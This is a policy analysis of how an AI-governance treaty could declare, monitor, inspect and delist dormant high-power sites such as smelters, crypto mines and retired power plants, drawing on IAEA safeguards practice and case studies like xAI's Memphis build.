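The factory was large and solid but had very little power by AI standards. The local utility could at first supply only about 8 megawatts. It soon raised this to about 50, enough to run about 38,000 H100s. The regional power authority did not approve 150 megawatts until November 2024, and xAI filled the gap with gas turbines that arrived on trailers.

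In the restart model's terms, the grid connection was the slowest item, and xAI worked around it. That weakens the case for concentrating on large connections, since a developer in enough of a hurry could choose any big building with a gas pipeline nearby. But xAI's workaround made its electricity expensive and caused local anger over air pollution. Mobile turbines are also scarcer now that other developers want them. They are noisy, hot and easy to see from above, so someone trying to hide a data center would probably prefer an existing substation.

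### From megawatts to chips

Running 100,000 H100s with their servers, network and cooling takes about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a 100-megawatt connection could support about 77,000 H100s, or somewhat fewer at the more cautious figure of 1.4 kilowatts. The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s would need only about 21 kilowatts.

Newer chips use more power but do more computation per watt. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 2.5 times as many operations a second at 16-bit precision. A standard rack of 72 B200s draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.67 kilowatts per chip. The building also needs power for cooling and other losses. At Hawesville, a 482-megawatt connection will support 401 megawatts of computing equipment, a ratio of 1.2. At that ratio, each B200 needs about 2 kilowatts of connection capacity.

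| Connection | H100s it could run | B200s it could run | H100-equivalents with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 77,000 | 50,000 | 125,000 |
| Massena East today, 435 megawatts | 335,000 | 218,000 | 544,000 |
| Hawesville, 482 megawatts | 371,000 | 241,000 | 603,000 |
| Paducah as planned, 1,800 megawatts | 1.4 million | 900,000 | 2.3 million |

The same connection therefore supports about 60 percent more computing with B200s than with H100s. The amount of computing a dormant site could support grows with each generation of chips even if the site doesn't change, so a figure in megawatts would stay accurate longer than one in H100-equivalents. Newer chips also make it possible to exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents with fewer chips and less power. Seven B200s are enough, and they need about 14 kilowatts.

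Intelligence services could probably locate 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 13 megawatts with H100s or 8 with B200s, but they might miss 1,000, which need about a tenth as much. A smelter uses far more power than that, so if someone filled Hawesville with chips, other governments would very likely notice once it was running. Having the site on a list of large connections beforehand could help them notice sooner.

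The site itself is a small part of the cost. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 a chip, the 77,000 H100s for a 100-megawatt site would cost about $2.4 billion. TeraWulf paid about $41 million for each 100 megawatts at Hawesville, less than 2 percent of the cost of the chips, although it still has to build the data center. A government that could afford the chips could easily afford the site, which would save it time.

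### How long a conversion takes

Nearly all the available dates are company schedules, and they start from different points. A lease often comes after months of design work and equipment orders, so counting from the lease makes a conversion look faster than it is. But commercial schedules, as at Palisades, also include time for financing, permits and a standard of reliability that a state in a hurry might do without. A state would save less time getting transformers and turbines, because AI developers already have a great deal of money and strong reasons to rush.

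When a site's first hall starts working also matters more than when its last one does. Ten megawatts is about 2 percent of Hawesville's connection, but it would run 7,700 H100s. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, those chips would pass the ban threshold in their draft in about a day and a half. The table therefore gives the time to first capacity where a date is available.

| Type of site | Example | Time until AI chips run | Strength of the evidence |
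|---|---|---|---|
| Empty factory with a small connection | xAI, Memphis | About 4 months to 100,000 H100s | Strong that it happened; the exact count of days is the company's |
| Mining company's sites | Core Scientific for AMD | 5 to 11 months from the contract to first capacity, 29 months for all five sites | Weak: a schedule, and some sites may not be former mines |
| Smelter that became a mine | Rockdale, second lease | About 22 months from the lease | Weak: inferred from the date the lease ends |
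| Smelter that became a mine | Massena East | No date | None: the mine is running, but the AI data center is only a proposal |
| Idle smelter with its connection intact | Hawesville | 12 to 18 months from the lease, or up to about two years from the purchase | Moderate: a signed lease and a published schedule, but nothing running |
| Retired coal plant with new generation | Homer City | At least two years from the announcement to first power | Weak: a schedule from 2025 for the power supply, not for the chips |
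| Former enrichment plant | Paducah | No date | None: a plan that also needs new power plants |

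## Which dormant sites the nuclear test would cover

xAI converted an appliance factory in about four months, so a list of every building that someone could convert quickly would be very long. The IAEA does not choose closed plants by speed either. It keeps a plant under safeguards because the plant was a nuclear facility and still has equipment it would need to be one again. To apply the same test to dormant powered sites, negotiators would have to find an AI counterpart for each of its terms.

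### Matching the terms

| Nuclear term | AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | AI chips | Good: both are scarce, countable and come from few suppliers |
| Shut-down facility | Data center whose chips are present but switched off | Good |
| Material left in pipes and filters, and stored waste | Spare and broken chips left in racks or storerooms | Good |
| Essential equipment | Substation, cooling, internal network and the right to draw power | Poor: other industries use most of it |
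| Closed-down facility | Site whose chips are gone but whose equipment remains | Good only for a former AI data center |
| Decommissioned for safeguards purposes | Site whose computing equipment is gone or unusable | Partial: the hall and substation may still work |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already covers some of these cases. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the draft requires owners to switch off chips when monitors cannot be sure what the chips are doing, and requires monitors to keep checking that they stay off. The IAEA treats shut-down reactors in a similar way. Because the draft counts broken chips as working ones, a hall with a pallet of broken H100s in its storeroom would not yet qualify as closed-down.

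Chips are an imperfect equivalent of nuclear material because a chip is both the item inspectors count and the machine that does the computing. Uranium needs separate equipment to enrich it, and a reprocessing plant without fuel still has dissolvers that few other industries could use. When an owner takes the chips out of a data center, the most specialized machinery leaves with them, and mostly electrical equipment and plumbing remain. Chips also account for most of a data center's cost, whereas fuel is a small part of a reactor's. An emptied data center has therefore lost much more of what it needs than an emptied reactor has, which weakens the case for watching it.

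### An equipment list for a powered site

The IAEA's criteria for essential equipment include whether an item is easy to obtain and whether it was designed for nuclear material. The list below applies these two ideas to a powered site. The replacement times for the network and rack power equipment are rough guesses, and the others are US waiting times for a new site.

| Item | Specific to computing? | Time to replace |
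|---|---|---|
| Right to draw power | No | One to several years |
| Transmission line, substation and main transformers | No | Two years or more |
| Cooling for dense racks | Partly | Up to a year |
| Equipment that distributes power to the racks | Mostly | Months |
| High-speed network between servers | Yes | Months |

The right to draw power belongs on the list because a site without it may have to join the same queue for a grid connection as undeveloped land. Inspectors could not photograph or seal this right, since it is a contract. The line and the transformers belong on the list for the same reason as the right to draw power. But any factory would want all three, so their presence does not show what the owner plans to do.

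Cooling is harder to judge. Pipes that carry liquid to server racks are rare outside computing, but outdoor chillers and cooling towers are ordinary equipment, and how much they reveal depends on the building. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100s need roughly 2,000 square meters of floor space. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of towers would be odd beside a small empty hall but would reveal nothing at a closed power plant.

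Few other businesses need cabinets and busbars that can deliver 120 kilowatts to a single rack. The network is even more distinctive, and a smelter would have no use for one like it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a reference design in which 8,192 AI chips need 256 switches to connect the servers and another 36 to connect those switches to each other. Copper cables between racks work up to about 3 meters and the usual optical ones up to about 50, so the layout has to be dense and exact.

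The hall, the backup generators and the external fiber-optic link are not on the list, because a developer can get a hall or a fiber link fairly quickly and hospitals have backup generators too.

The items in the table that take longest to replace are useful to any industry, while those that only a data center needs can be replaced in months. A powered site has nothing like a reprocessing plant's dissolver, which is both specialized and slow to replace. Removing the site's network would delay a determined owner by a few months. Removing its substation would delay the owner by years, but would also destroy something a battery factory could have used. The list could therefore help inspectors recognize a site that is ready for AI chips, but it includes little that they could reasonably ask an owner to disable.

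A nuclear-style equipment list would work much better for underwater data centers. Their hulls are pressure vessels, and Teague and colleagues count only 14 to 17 countries that can design and build full-sized submarines. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site would need. On land, tens of thousands of firms can supply the concrete, steel and cooling. Teague and colleagues think an evader is less likely to build underwater than underground or in a disguised industrial building, mostly because of these obstacles and the difficulty of maintenance. This is more a judgment than a measurement, because they studied only the underwater option in detail. If they are right, the likelier hiding places are also the ones with the least distinctive equipment.

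### Former data centers, mines and smelters

A former AI data center is directly comparable to a closed-down nuclear plant. It once held the controlled item, its state had probably declared the site, and it may still have everything on the equipment list. Few such sites exist today because demand is strong enough that owners usually refill their halls with newer chips.

An agreement would create more dormant sites. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, under monitoring. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into a manageable number of larger facilities, and so would the chips from any building that monitors could not secure. Each move would leave a building with its power and cooling intact, and the state's next register of chips would omit that building.

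A closed-down status would fill that gap with little extra work, since the state would already have told the other parties about the building. Many of the emptied rooms would be too small to bother with, but the large halls that monitors had judged impossible to secure are worth keeping on a list.

Cryptocurrency mines are a partial parallel. A mine has a large power supply, machines that run day and night, and staff who know how to maintain them. But bitcoin mining chips perform one kind of calculation and cannot train an AI model, so the typical mine has never held the controlled item. It usually also lacks dense cooling and a high-speed network. Mines still matter because of their size. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that could power nearly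 8 million H100s. Many of those mines were running, so dormant sites account for only part of that capacity.

Smelters and retired power plants are a weak parallel to closed nuclear facilities. They have a power line, a substation, and sometimes a right to draw power, but no equipment specific to computing. They were not built to hold AI chips and have never held any.

Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit any building found to have unusually high power use, which might mean visiting every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has secretly turned one into a data center. This is a sensible precaution and not much work, but it relies on first detecting high consumption. An idle smelter draws very little power, so inspectors would notice a conversion only after the chips were running. There is reason to want earlier warning about such sites because of what someone might do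 there next, but the IAEA does not decide that a plant is closed-down on that basis.

### Lighter declarations for the weak cases

The Additional Protocol already covers places that are not nuclear facilities, and some of its less demanding declarations may suit smelters and power plants better than closed-down status does.

In an example from the IAEA guidance, a company with no nuclear business holds several hundred tonnes of uranium oxide for making ceramics. The state must declare the stock, but estimates are good enough. States must also declare uranium mines that have closed for good, giving the location, the status and a production capacity of zero. An entry this short would be about right for a smelter, with megawatts in place of tonnes. In both cases, though, the duty exists because of uranium, and a smelter has no chips, which would be the equivalent of uranium here.

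Equipment manufacture is a more useful comparison. The Protocol requires a state to declare where firms make certain specialized items, such as rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and on what scale. When a firm stops, the state files a final declaration and need not report again unless the work resumes, even if the firm keeps all its machine tools. The case for tracking an idle smelter is much weaker than the case for tracking an idle workshop that once made parts for enrichment plants.

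An AI agreement could still apply the idea to the makers of high-speed switches and liquid cooling units for racks. Large deliveries to a district with no declared data center would be a useful warning, even if they went to a smelter, factory or warehouse that nobody had thought of listing.

The Protocol also requires each state to submit its plans for developing the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, once the appropriate authorities have approved them, and to update them annually. An AI version could cover planned data centers, including those on dormant sites. It would cover Paducah, where the US government plans to put a data center, but not a smelter that nobody has plans for. It could miss purely private projects, so the reporting duty might work better if it began when a utility or regulator approved a large new electrical load.

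The IAEA can also ask about activities at a specific place outside a declared site if it thinks they may be connected with the site, and the state must make "every reasonable effort" to answer. The equivalent for AI would be to ask about one named smelter and state the reason for asking.

All of this would cause some controversy. Rosenthal and colleagues include fuel-cycle plans, private research and activities near a site in their discussion of constitutional limits on what a state can be required to report. But declaring plans and answering specific questions would burden far fewer owners than a permanent list would. This approach also fits the worry about a smelter, which is that someone will decide to use it.

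### Testing the entry rules

Negotiators could decide which sites to list by their megawatts, their past use or the equipment still in place. The table applies each rule to five sites. The first is hypothetical, Massena East is shown as it would be if its mine shut down, and the other three are shown as they were before anyone began converting them. The equipment entries are inferred from the type of site.

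| Site | May draw 10 megawatts or more | Has held a large number of AI chips | Has computing-specific equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former AI data center with a 15-megawatt connection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Massena East, a mine in a former smelter | Yes | No | Some |
| Hawesville smelter | Yes | No | No |
| Homer City power plant | Probably not | No | No |
| Appliance factory in Memphis | No | No | No |

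The megawatt rule treats an old data center and a smelter alike. The sites it covers also depend on how it counts megawatts. It would list Homer City if it counted the capacity of the site's power lines, but probably not if it counted the power the site has permission to draw.

A rule based on past use would be the closest to nuclear practice and would cover the fewest sites. But an owner could empty a hall shortly before the agreement came into force and argue that it had never been a declared data center. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by covering plants that a state used at any time since 1 January 1946. An AI agreement would need to cover only the past few years of use, because large clusters of AI chips are recent.

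The equipment rule adapts best to changes in a site, but it needs someone to go inside and look.

The IAEA glossary suggests a way to combine past use and equipment. It defines a reprocessing plant as one "especially designed for or containing essential equipment capable of" reprocessing, so a plant can qualify before it has handled any fuel. An AI version might list any site that has held more than an agreed number of AI chips, or that was designed or fitted out to hold them. The former data center would qualify at once, and so would a new hall that has not yet received any chips. Massena East would qualify when dense cooling or a high-speed network was installed. Hawesville and Homer City would qualify when their owners committed to building a data center.

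Under this rule, the Memphis factory would have gone on the list when xAI began work, giving only about four months' warning. But a list of dormant sites with large connections would have given no warning, because the factory would not have been on it.

### Why no power threshold reaches small clusters

A megawatt rule is still attractive because utilities already know the figures and inspectors would not have to go inside. How low the threshold would have to be depends on how much computing an agreement allows. *How to Catch a GPU* collects the limits in several proposed agreements, including one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, which both cap a cluster's operations per second. The table converts these limits into numbers of H100s at 16-bit precision and into power at 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

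| Proposed rule | Limit | H100s | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitored facility | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 0.02 megawatts |
| Miotti and colleagues, license | 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second | About 100 | 0.13 megawatts |
| Aguirre, license | 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second | About 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second | About 10,000 | 13 megawatts |
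| Aguirre, ban | 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | About 100,000 | 130 megawatts |

Only the two bans correspond to unusually large power connections. *How to Catch a GPU* uses a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which was probably an undercount even then. Mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and some large hospitals and universities use power on the same scale. A list of the idle connections of this size would be long but manageable.

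At 1 megawatt, the group also includes hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. At 0.1 megawatts, it includes 10,000 to 30,000 data centers as well as ordinary commercial customers, who number in the millions in the United States alone. Sixteen H100s need 0.02 megawatts, a fifth of that power.

Overhead images do not make a lower threshold workable. In one test, an automated classifier used satellite images to identify every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample, but it missed all four of the smaller ones. A 1-megawatt data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, and a 0.1-megawatt one fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

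A state could also stay under a threshold of 10 megawatts by dividing its chips among smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers to train one model. Each data center would have 5,000 chips and need about 6 megawatts, so the rule would cover none of them. Scher and Thiergart suppose that the split might make the training run 30 percent more expensive, which a government set on cheating could afford. Splitting a run is difficult, and in 2024 the largest runs still used only one or a few data centers, but they expected it to become practical.

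Lowering the threshold to 5 megawatts would cover those 20 sites and many others. Scher and Thiergart object to such a rule even for working data centers, because more than 80 percent of data center power in 2024 went to work other than AI and some of the buildings ran classified government networks. A rule covering every idle connection of that size would succeed even less often.

A rule like the Protocol's on uranium stocks could partly address owners who split their capacity among small sites. Under the Protocol, a state must declare any location with more than ten tonnes of unprocessed uranium, and also locations with more than one tonne if the national total exceeds ten. A similar rule could count connections between 1 and 10 megawatts whenever one owner's total exceeded 10 megawatts. It might catch a careless company, but a government could evade it by putting each site under a different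 name.

Any fixed threshold would also lose value with time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If both trends continued, the power needed to train a model of a given ability would fall as

P(t) = P<sub>0</sub> ÷ (3 × 1.6)<sup>t</sup>

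where P<sub>0</sub> is the power needed today and t is the number of years. A model that takes 10 megawatts now would take about 0.4 megawatts in two years. An agreement that restricted AI research would slow the first trend, and an evader with only old chips would not benefit from the second, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

Below about 10 megawatts, a verifier has to track the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer this for sites of any size, because fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips and millions of buildings could hold them. But the research group Epoch AI has traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. If those were H100s, they would need about 1,300 megawatts. Housing them in a few large clusters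 would require connections like Hawesville's, but a thousand buildings with the power supply of a large hotel could hold 1,000 chips each.

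## How a declared list would run

No government or international body keeps a list of dormant powered sites, and none of the draft agreements would create one. Such a list can follow the steps of nuclear safeguards, with changes where a substation differs from a reactor. The design below assumes that negotiators have settled which sites belong on the list and that an international inspectorate, like the technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues, runs it. The deadlines and intervals are illustrative.

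### What a state declares for each site

A nuclear operator has to describe a whole process plant. The owner of an idle smelter could fill in a much shorter form.

| Entry | What the state declares | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates, boundary and a map of the large buildings | Satellite images |
| Status | Owner, last use and the date it stopped | Company filings, a visit |
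| Right to draw power | Megawatts, whether firm or interruptible, and when the contract ends | Utility records |
| Electrical equipment | Line voltage, and the number and rating of the main transformers | Images for the number, nameplates for the rating |
| Generation on site | Type and megawatts | Images, a visit |
| Halls | Floor area, condition, and any dense cooling, racks or server network | A visit |
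| Recent consumption | Megawatt-hours for each of the past 24 months | Meter readings |
| Known plans | Any pending sale, lease, permit or request for power | Utility and permit records |

The form needs separate figures for the right to draw power and for the equipment, because they matter for different evaders. A company can use only as much power as the smallest of three limits allows:

P = min(right to draw, transformers, line)

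Suppose a site has a 300-megawatt line, 200 megawatts of transformers and a contract for 20 megawatts. A private owner could run 20 megawatts of chips there. A government could raise the contract limit with a signature, so inspectors worried about a government should plan for the 200 megawatts the transformers can handle, provided the wider network can deliver that much.

The form should leave out details such as what an owner pays for electricity, which inspectors do not need, and the settings of a substation's protective equipment, which would help a saboteur more than an inspector. The parties would probably keep the whole list confidential because it, too, could help a saboteur.

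A confidential exchange might also be the easiest way to begin. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path to their agreement that starts with the United States and China giving each other annual confidential disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers. Either government could add a list of dormant sites to such a disclosure long before it accepted inspectors.

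In the IAEA glossary, an "undeclared facility" can include a closed-down one that the state should have reported. If an AI agreement copied this, omitting an eligible smelter from the list would be a breach even if nobody had touched the building. This rule would be useful because inspectors would not have to prove that anyone planned to use the site. But governments know far less about idle factories than about reactors, so honest omissions would be common. A state could have 60 days to add a missing site before the omission counted as a breach.

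### Yearly updates and notices in between

On a fixed date each year, the state would correct each entry or confirm that it had not changed. The confirmation would give inspectors a formal statement to test, which is also why nuclear operators file inventories of zero.

Some events cannot wait for the annual update. The state would report within 14 days, the notice period that the draft by Scher and colleagues sets for moving chips, when

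- an owner decides to install computing equipment of any kind
- an owner applies for more power or signs a new supply contract
- a large transformer, a gas turbine or dense cooling equipment arrives
- the site's previous business starts again.

The first event gives the earliest warning but is the easiest to hide, because a company can make the decision in private. Utilities could act as a second source. They learn of a conversion when the owner asks for power, and they have their own reasons to keep track. In an October 2026 filing about PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, the US Department of Energy told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power, that it would help to track continuously whether large projects enter service or are delayed, reduced or canceled. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*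 (Howland, 2026) reported that the department wanted customers to pay for the power plants built to serve them. The same tracking would show a dormant site coming back into use.

### What electricity records can show

A truly idle site uses very little power, so a large added load would stand out in its records. Suppose lights, pumps and alarms at a closed smelter draw 0.2 megawatts, or about 144 megawatt-hours a month. A thousand H100s would add 1.3 megawatts, raising the monthly total to about 1,080 megawatt-hours, more than seven times as much. At a working 100-megawatt mine, the same chips would add about 1 percent, which ordinary variation would hide.

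One advantage of a list is that a much smaller cluster would stand out at a known site with a known baseline than in a search of a whole country. Scher and colleagues consider the country-wide search. In their table of methods for international verification, they rate power monitoring as very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and give it no rating for clusters of 1,000 or fewer.

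Electricity records miss any power that the owner generates on site, as xAI did in Memphis with turbines on trailers. They also change late, because a crew can install most of a data center before switching much of it on, although testing the cooling and electrical equipment may give a little warning. The totals don't show whether a restarted potline or an AI cluster used the power. More detailed readings would help somewhat, but Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to tell from power use what chips are doing when a well-resourced state wants to disguise it.

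The fourth weakness is that a government could falsify the records. To check them, the inspectorate could install its own sealed meter at the substation and receive the readings remotely, much as the IAEA does with data from some nuclear plants where the state permits it. The meter would still miss electricity generated on the site itself.

Scher and colleagues expect electricity data to be less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier to share. That is probably true between governments, but in 2024 American cryptocurrency mining companies fought hard to keep their electricity data from their own government.

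### What satellite images can show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests ordinary daylight images on two large sites. At a resolution of 50 centimeters, a trained analyst can usually identify substations, cooling towers, rows of backup generators and gas turbines. To identify the small fans on air-cooled chillers, the analyst needs a resolution better than 30 centimeters.

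One of the two sites, a planned 100-megawatt data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, shows how images can be used to test a declaration. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems not to have neared completion until August. The same kind of comparison could test a state's declaration that a site was still idle.

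The other site was xAI's in Memphis. An analyst could infer from the size of a new substation that it would supply about 150 megawatts, which the local utility's announcements broadly confirmed. Counting the cooling equipment was less precise, giving 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300. Photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines in Memphis in April 2025, when xAI had permission for 15. Satellite images could have supported the same count.

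An idle smelter is harder to monitor from images than a construction site. It already has a substation and power lines, so neither would indicate new activity. Its roof may be large enough to hide most of the work, and in hot countries even the substation may be indoors. Daylight images cannot show chips, racks or indoor chillers, so an analyst would look for new cooling equipment and generators outside, fresh trenches, and trucks at doors unused for years.

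The Federation considers images more useful for following construction than for following a finished site's operations, and doubts that analysts can reliably use them to find data centers from scratch. A list solves part of the search problem by telling analysts where to look. Clouds can still block the view, and a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

Thermal images may suit idle sites better, since a closed building should be about as warm as its surroundings. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 meters across. The Federation leaves testing such images on data centers to future research. The images would reveal chips only once the chips were running.

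Power lines are most useful for checking whether the list is complete. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as large data centers. A government could bury a line, but satellites would see the digging, which would take a long time. Another government could follow the large lines in a country to their ends and ask about any quiet industrial site missing from the list. The images would not show whether a line was live or how much power the owner had a right to draw.

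### How often to check

The IAEA plans its checks around conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the nuclear material into weapon components. Under its older Safeguards Criteria, it checked unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, spent fuel every three months, and low-enriched uranium once a year. These intervals only loosely matched conversion times, since a state might convert plutonium metal within days.

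For AI, it would be a mistake to base the inspection interval on the length of a training run. With ideal scaling, the 77,000 H100s that a 100-megawatt site could hold would pass the draft agreement's ban threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about four hours, and nobody can inspect 200 sites that often. Even a meter that raised an alarm after one day would be too late to prevent the violation, since the run could by then have reached about 6.6 times the threshold. The alarm would still be worth having, because the same chips would need about 15 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

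The interval has to follow the site's conversion time instead. Only part of that time is useful to inspectors, since an owner can arrange the finance, the design and the orders without touching the site. Let V be the number of days of visible work before the chips run, R the days needed to examine a suspicious sign and send someone, and n the number of checks that should fall within the remaining time. The longest acceptable interval is then

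I = (V − R) ÷ n.

Suppose each check has a 70 percent chance of revealing work under way. Three independent checks would all miss it about 3 percent of the time (0.3<sup>3</sup>), so n = 3 seems reasonable. The table assumes that R is 14 days and that visible work takes up the second half of the conversion time.

| Condition of the site | Example | Conversion time | Visible work | Interval between checks |
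|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cooling and rack power in place | Emptied AI data center | 60 days | 30 days | 5 days |
| Usable hall and live substation | Closed mine or intact smelter | 120 days | 60 days | 15 days |
| No usable hall, or equipment set up only to send power out | Cleared smelter or retired power plant | 365 days | 182 days | 56 days |

The 60 days are a guess at how long it takes to install chips and a network when everything else is ready. The 120 days come from xAI's pace in Memphis. That limit may seem harsh for a smelter, given Hawesville's slower schedule, but a government in a hurry could presumably match xAI at a site that already had a hall and a substation.

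These intervals depend heavily on how much of the work is visible. If the work were visible only during the last quarter of the 120 days, the second interval would fall from 15 days to about five. The verifier also has to use different kinds of checks, because three images of a closed roof would all miss the same indoor work. It could alternate images with meter readings and searches of permit records.

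Sealed meters and cameras at the loading doors would suit the first group better than buying images every five days, which would work poorly, especially in a cloudy region. Owners might also accept this equipment more readily, since a former AI data center would already have been under inspection.

### What visits add

Annual visits alone could not provide timely warning. An owner who knew that inspectors came every June could start work in July and have chips running by November. A 120-day conversion would be visible for 60 days, and setting aside 14 of those for a response leaves 46 days when a visit would be useful. If inspectors instead came once a year on a random date, the chance of their arriving on one of those days would be 46 ÷ 365, or about 13 percent.

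Visits matter because they let inspectors see indoors. On the first visit, inspectors would compare the site with its declaration, read the transformers' nameplates, photograph the halls and seal the switches that feed unused ones. On later visits, they would look for changes, check the seals and read the meter. The owner could break a seal at any time after giving notice, so a seal would not stop a new business from moving in.

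Half a day should be enough to inspect most sites because, as Scher and colleagues remark, anyone inside a large data center can tell immediately what it is. Giving operators a day's notice would do little harm, since a crew could hardly strip thousands of chips and their cooling from a hall overnight without leaving traces.

Inspectors would choose some visits at random. The IAEA already has a similar arrangement with the five nuclear-weapon states, in which each state gives it a list of eligible facilities and the agency selects those where it will apply safeguards. The United States and China, the countries that matter most here, have therefore both accepted selection by an international inspectorate for some civil nuclear plants.

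Random visits work much better against a scheme that uses many sites. If inspectors made 60 random visits a year to a list of 200 sites, they would average between seven and eight visits in any 46-day window. The chance that at least one of those visits reached a single converted site would be about 4 percent, but if a state had split its chips among 20 of the listed sites, the chance of reaching at least one of them would be about 55 percent. Splitting the chips makes each site harder to detect with satellites and meters, but the higher chance of a visit partly makes up for that.

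### Leaving the list and returning to it

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a converted plant must have no head start over an ordinary plant in making chemical weapons. If a similar test governed removal from the list, a powered site could be removed on any of three grounds.

| Ground for removal | Evidence | What would bring the site back |
|---|---|---|
| Main transformers removed | A visit, and proof that they were sold or scrapped | An order for replacements |
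| Right to draw power surrendered | Utility records showing that another customer now uses the capacity | A new request for power |
| New use verified | A visit, and several months of matching consumption | The new business closes or shrinks |

Removing the transformers is the strongest ground, because new ones take years to arrive. Inspectors would need to know where the old ones went, because if the owner had kept one in a warehouse, as North Korea did with its lathes, the delay would fall to perhaps weeks.

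Giving up the right to draw power is good evidence that a private company will keep a site dormant, since it would have to rejoin the queue for a connection, but weaker evidence for a government, which could restore the right in a day. The IAEA can end safeguards on nuclear material that has become "practicably irrecoverable", and a similar test could be applied to a site's power. Once a utility has committed that power to a hospital and a steelworks, a government could get it back only by cutting those customers off, which people would notice.

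A new use should take up most of the connection. If a battery factory used 80 of a site's 100 megawatts, the remaining 20 could still power about 15,000 H100s, so the site would stay on the list for those 20 megawatts. A site that became an AI data center would move to the register of chips. If a bitcoin mine restarted, its entry should probably be suspended instead of deleted, because the mine may soon switch off again.

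The state would propose removing a site from the list, and the inspectorate would decide after a visit, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. The nuclear rules set no deadline for that decision, and an open-ended wait would be unfair to a private owner trying to sell a smelter. The inspectorate could have 90 days to agree or to refuse with written reasons. If it did neither, the site would leave the list. The United States and China might each insist on a right to object. An objection could keep a site listed for another six months, and longer only with new evidence.

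A site could return to the list more easily than it left. Any event in the table's last column would require the state to declare the site again within 30 days. Similarly, nuclear material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards must come back under them before a state stores it with safeguarded material. Inspectors would keep the right to visit sites that had left the list, as they do with decommissioned reactors in states with an Additional Protocol.

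### Records that already exist

Retired power plants are the best documented of these sites in the United States. The US Energy Information Administration runs ten surveys of the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity (EIA, 2025). Its generator inventory covers plants of 1 megawatt or more and includes the capacity, location and retirement date of retired units. An official could draft a first list of retired plants from it fairly quickly. But these records cover electricity supply, and do not show how much power a retired plant's owner could draw or whether the substation still works.

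The European Union requires operators of working data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a database every year. The public sees only combined figures. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, so a secret military data center would not have to report. An idle smelter would not have to either, because it has no computing equipment.

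Cryptocurrency mines are the worst documented. Their electricity use is often hidden in private contracts with utilities or tied up in lawsuits, according to Truthout's *Crypto mining may use more electricity than the entire state of Washington*. Small mines may need no local permit and move often. By early 2024 the EIA had counted 137 American mines but had locations for only 52, according to EUCI's *Facing a growing crypto-mining sector, the U.S. to require reports*. The EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) estimates their share of national electricity use at 0.6 to 2.3 percent.

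In early 2024 the EIA used emergency powers to start a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners. The survey covered each facility, its electricity consumption and demand, and the number of machines installed, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators. The answers would have supplied much of the declaration above.

The survey lasted only weeks. Riot Platforms, which owns the Rockdale mine, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued on 22 February, complaining of contrived urgency and "invasive government data collection", according to Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024). A Texas judge issued a temporary restraining order the next day. On 1 March the government settled, and Fortune (2024) reported that it would withdraw the survey. The EIA also agreed to destroy the answers it had already received,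 according to the American Public Power Association.

An owner of the kind of site a list would cover sued to avoid reporting its power use, and won. But the case was largely about the rushed procedure, and the EIA still has legal authority to demand information from major energy consumers. A government that wanted a list would do better to go through ordinary public consultation, even if that took a year.

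The EIA has been more careful with data centers. In March 2026 it began three voluntary pilot studies covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington State and the Washington, DC, area (EIA 2026). The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objected that each company had to report on only one data center, and published the agency's reply that it planned a mandatory survey. The EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, hoped to assemble "a patchwork quilt" of findings before launching a main survey, according to Kearney of Reuters.

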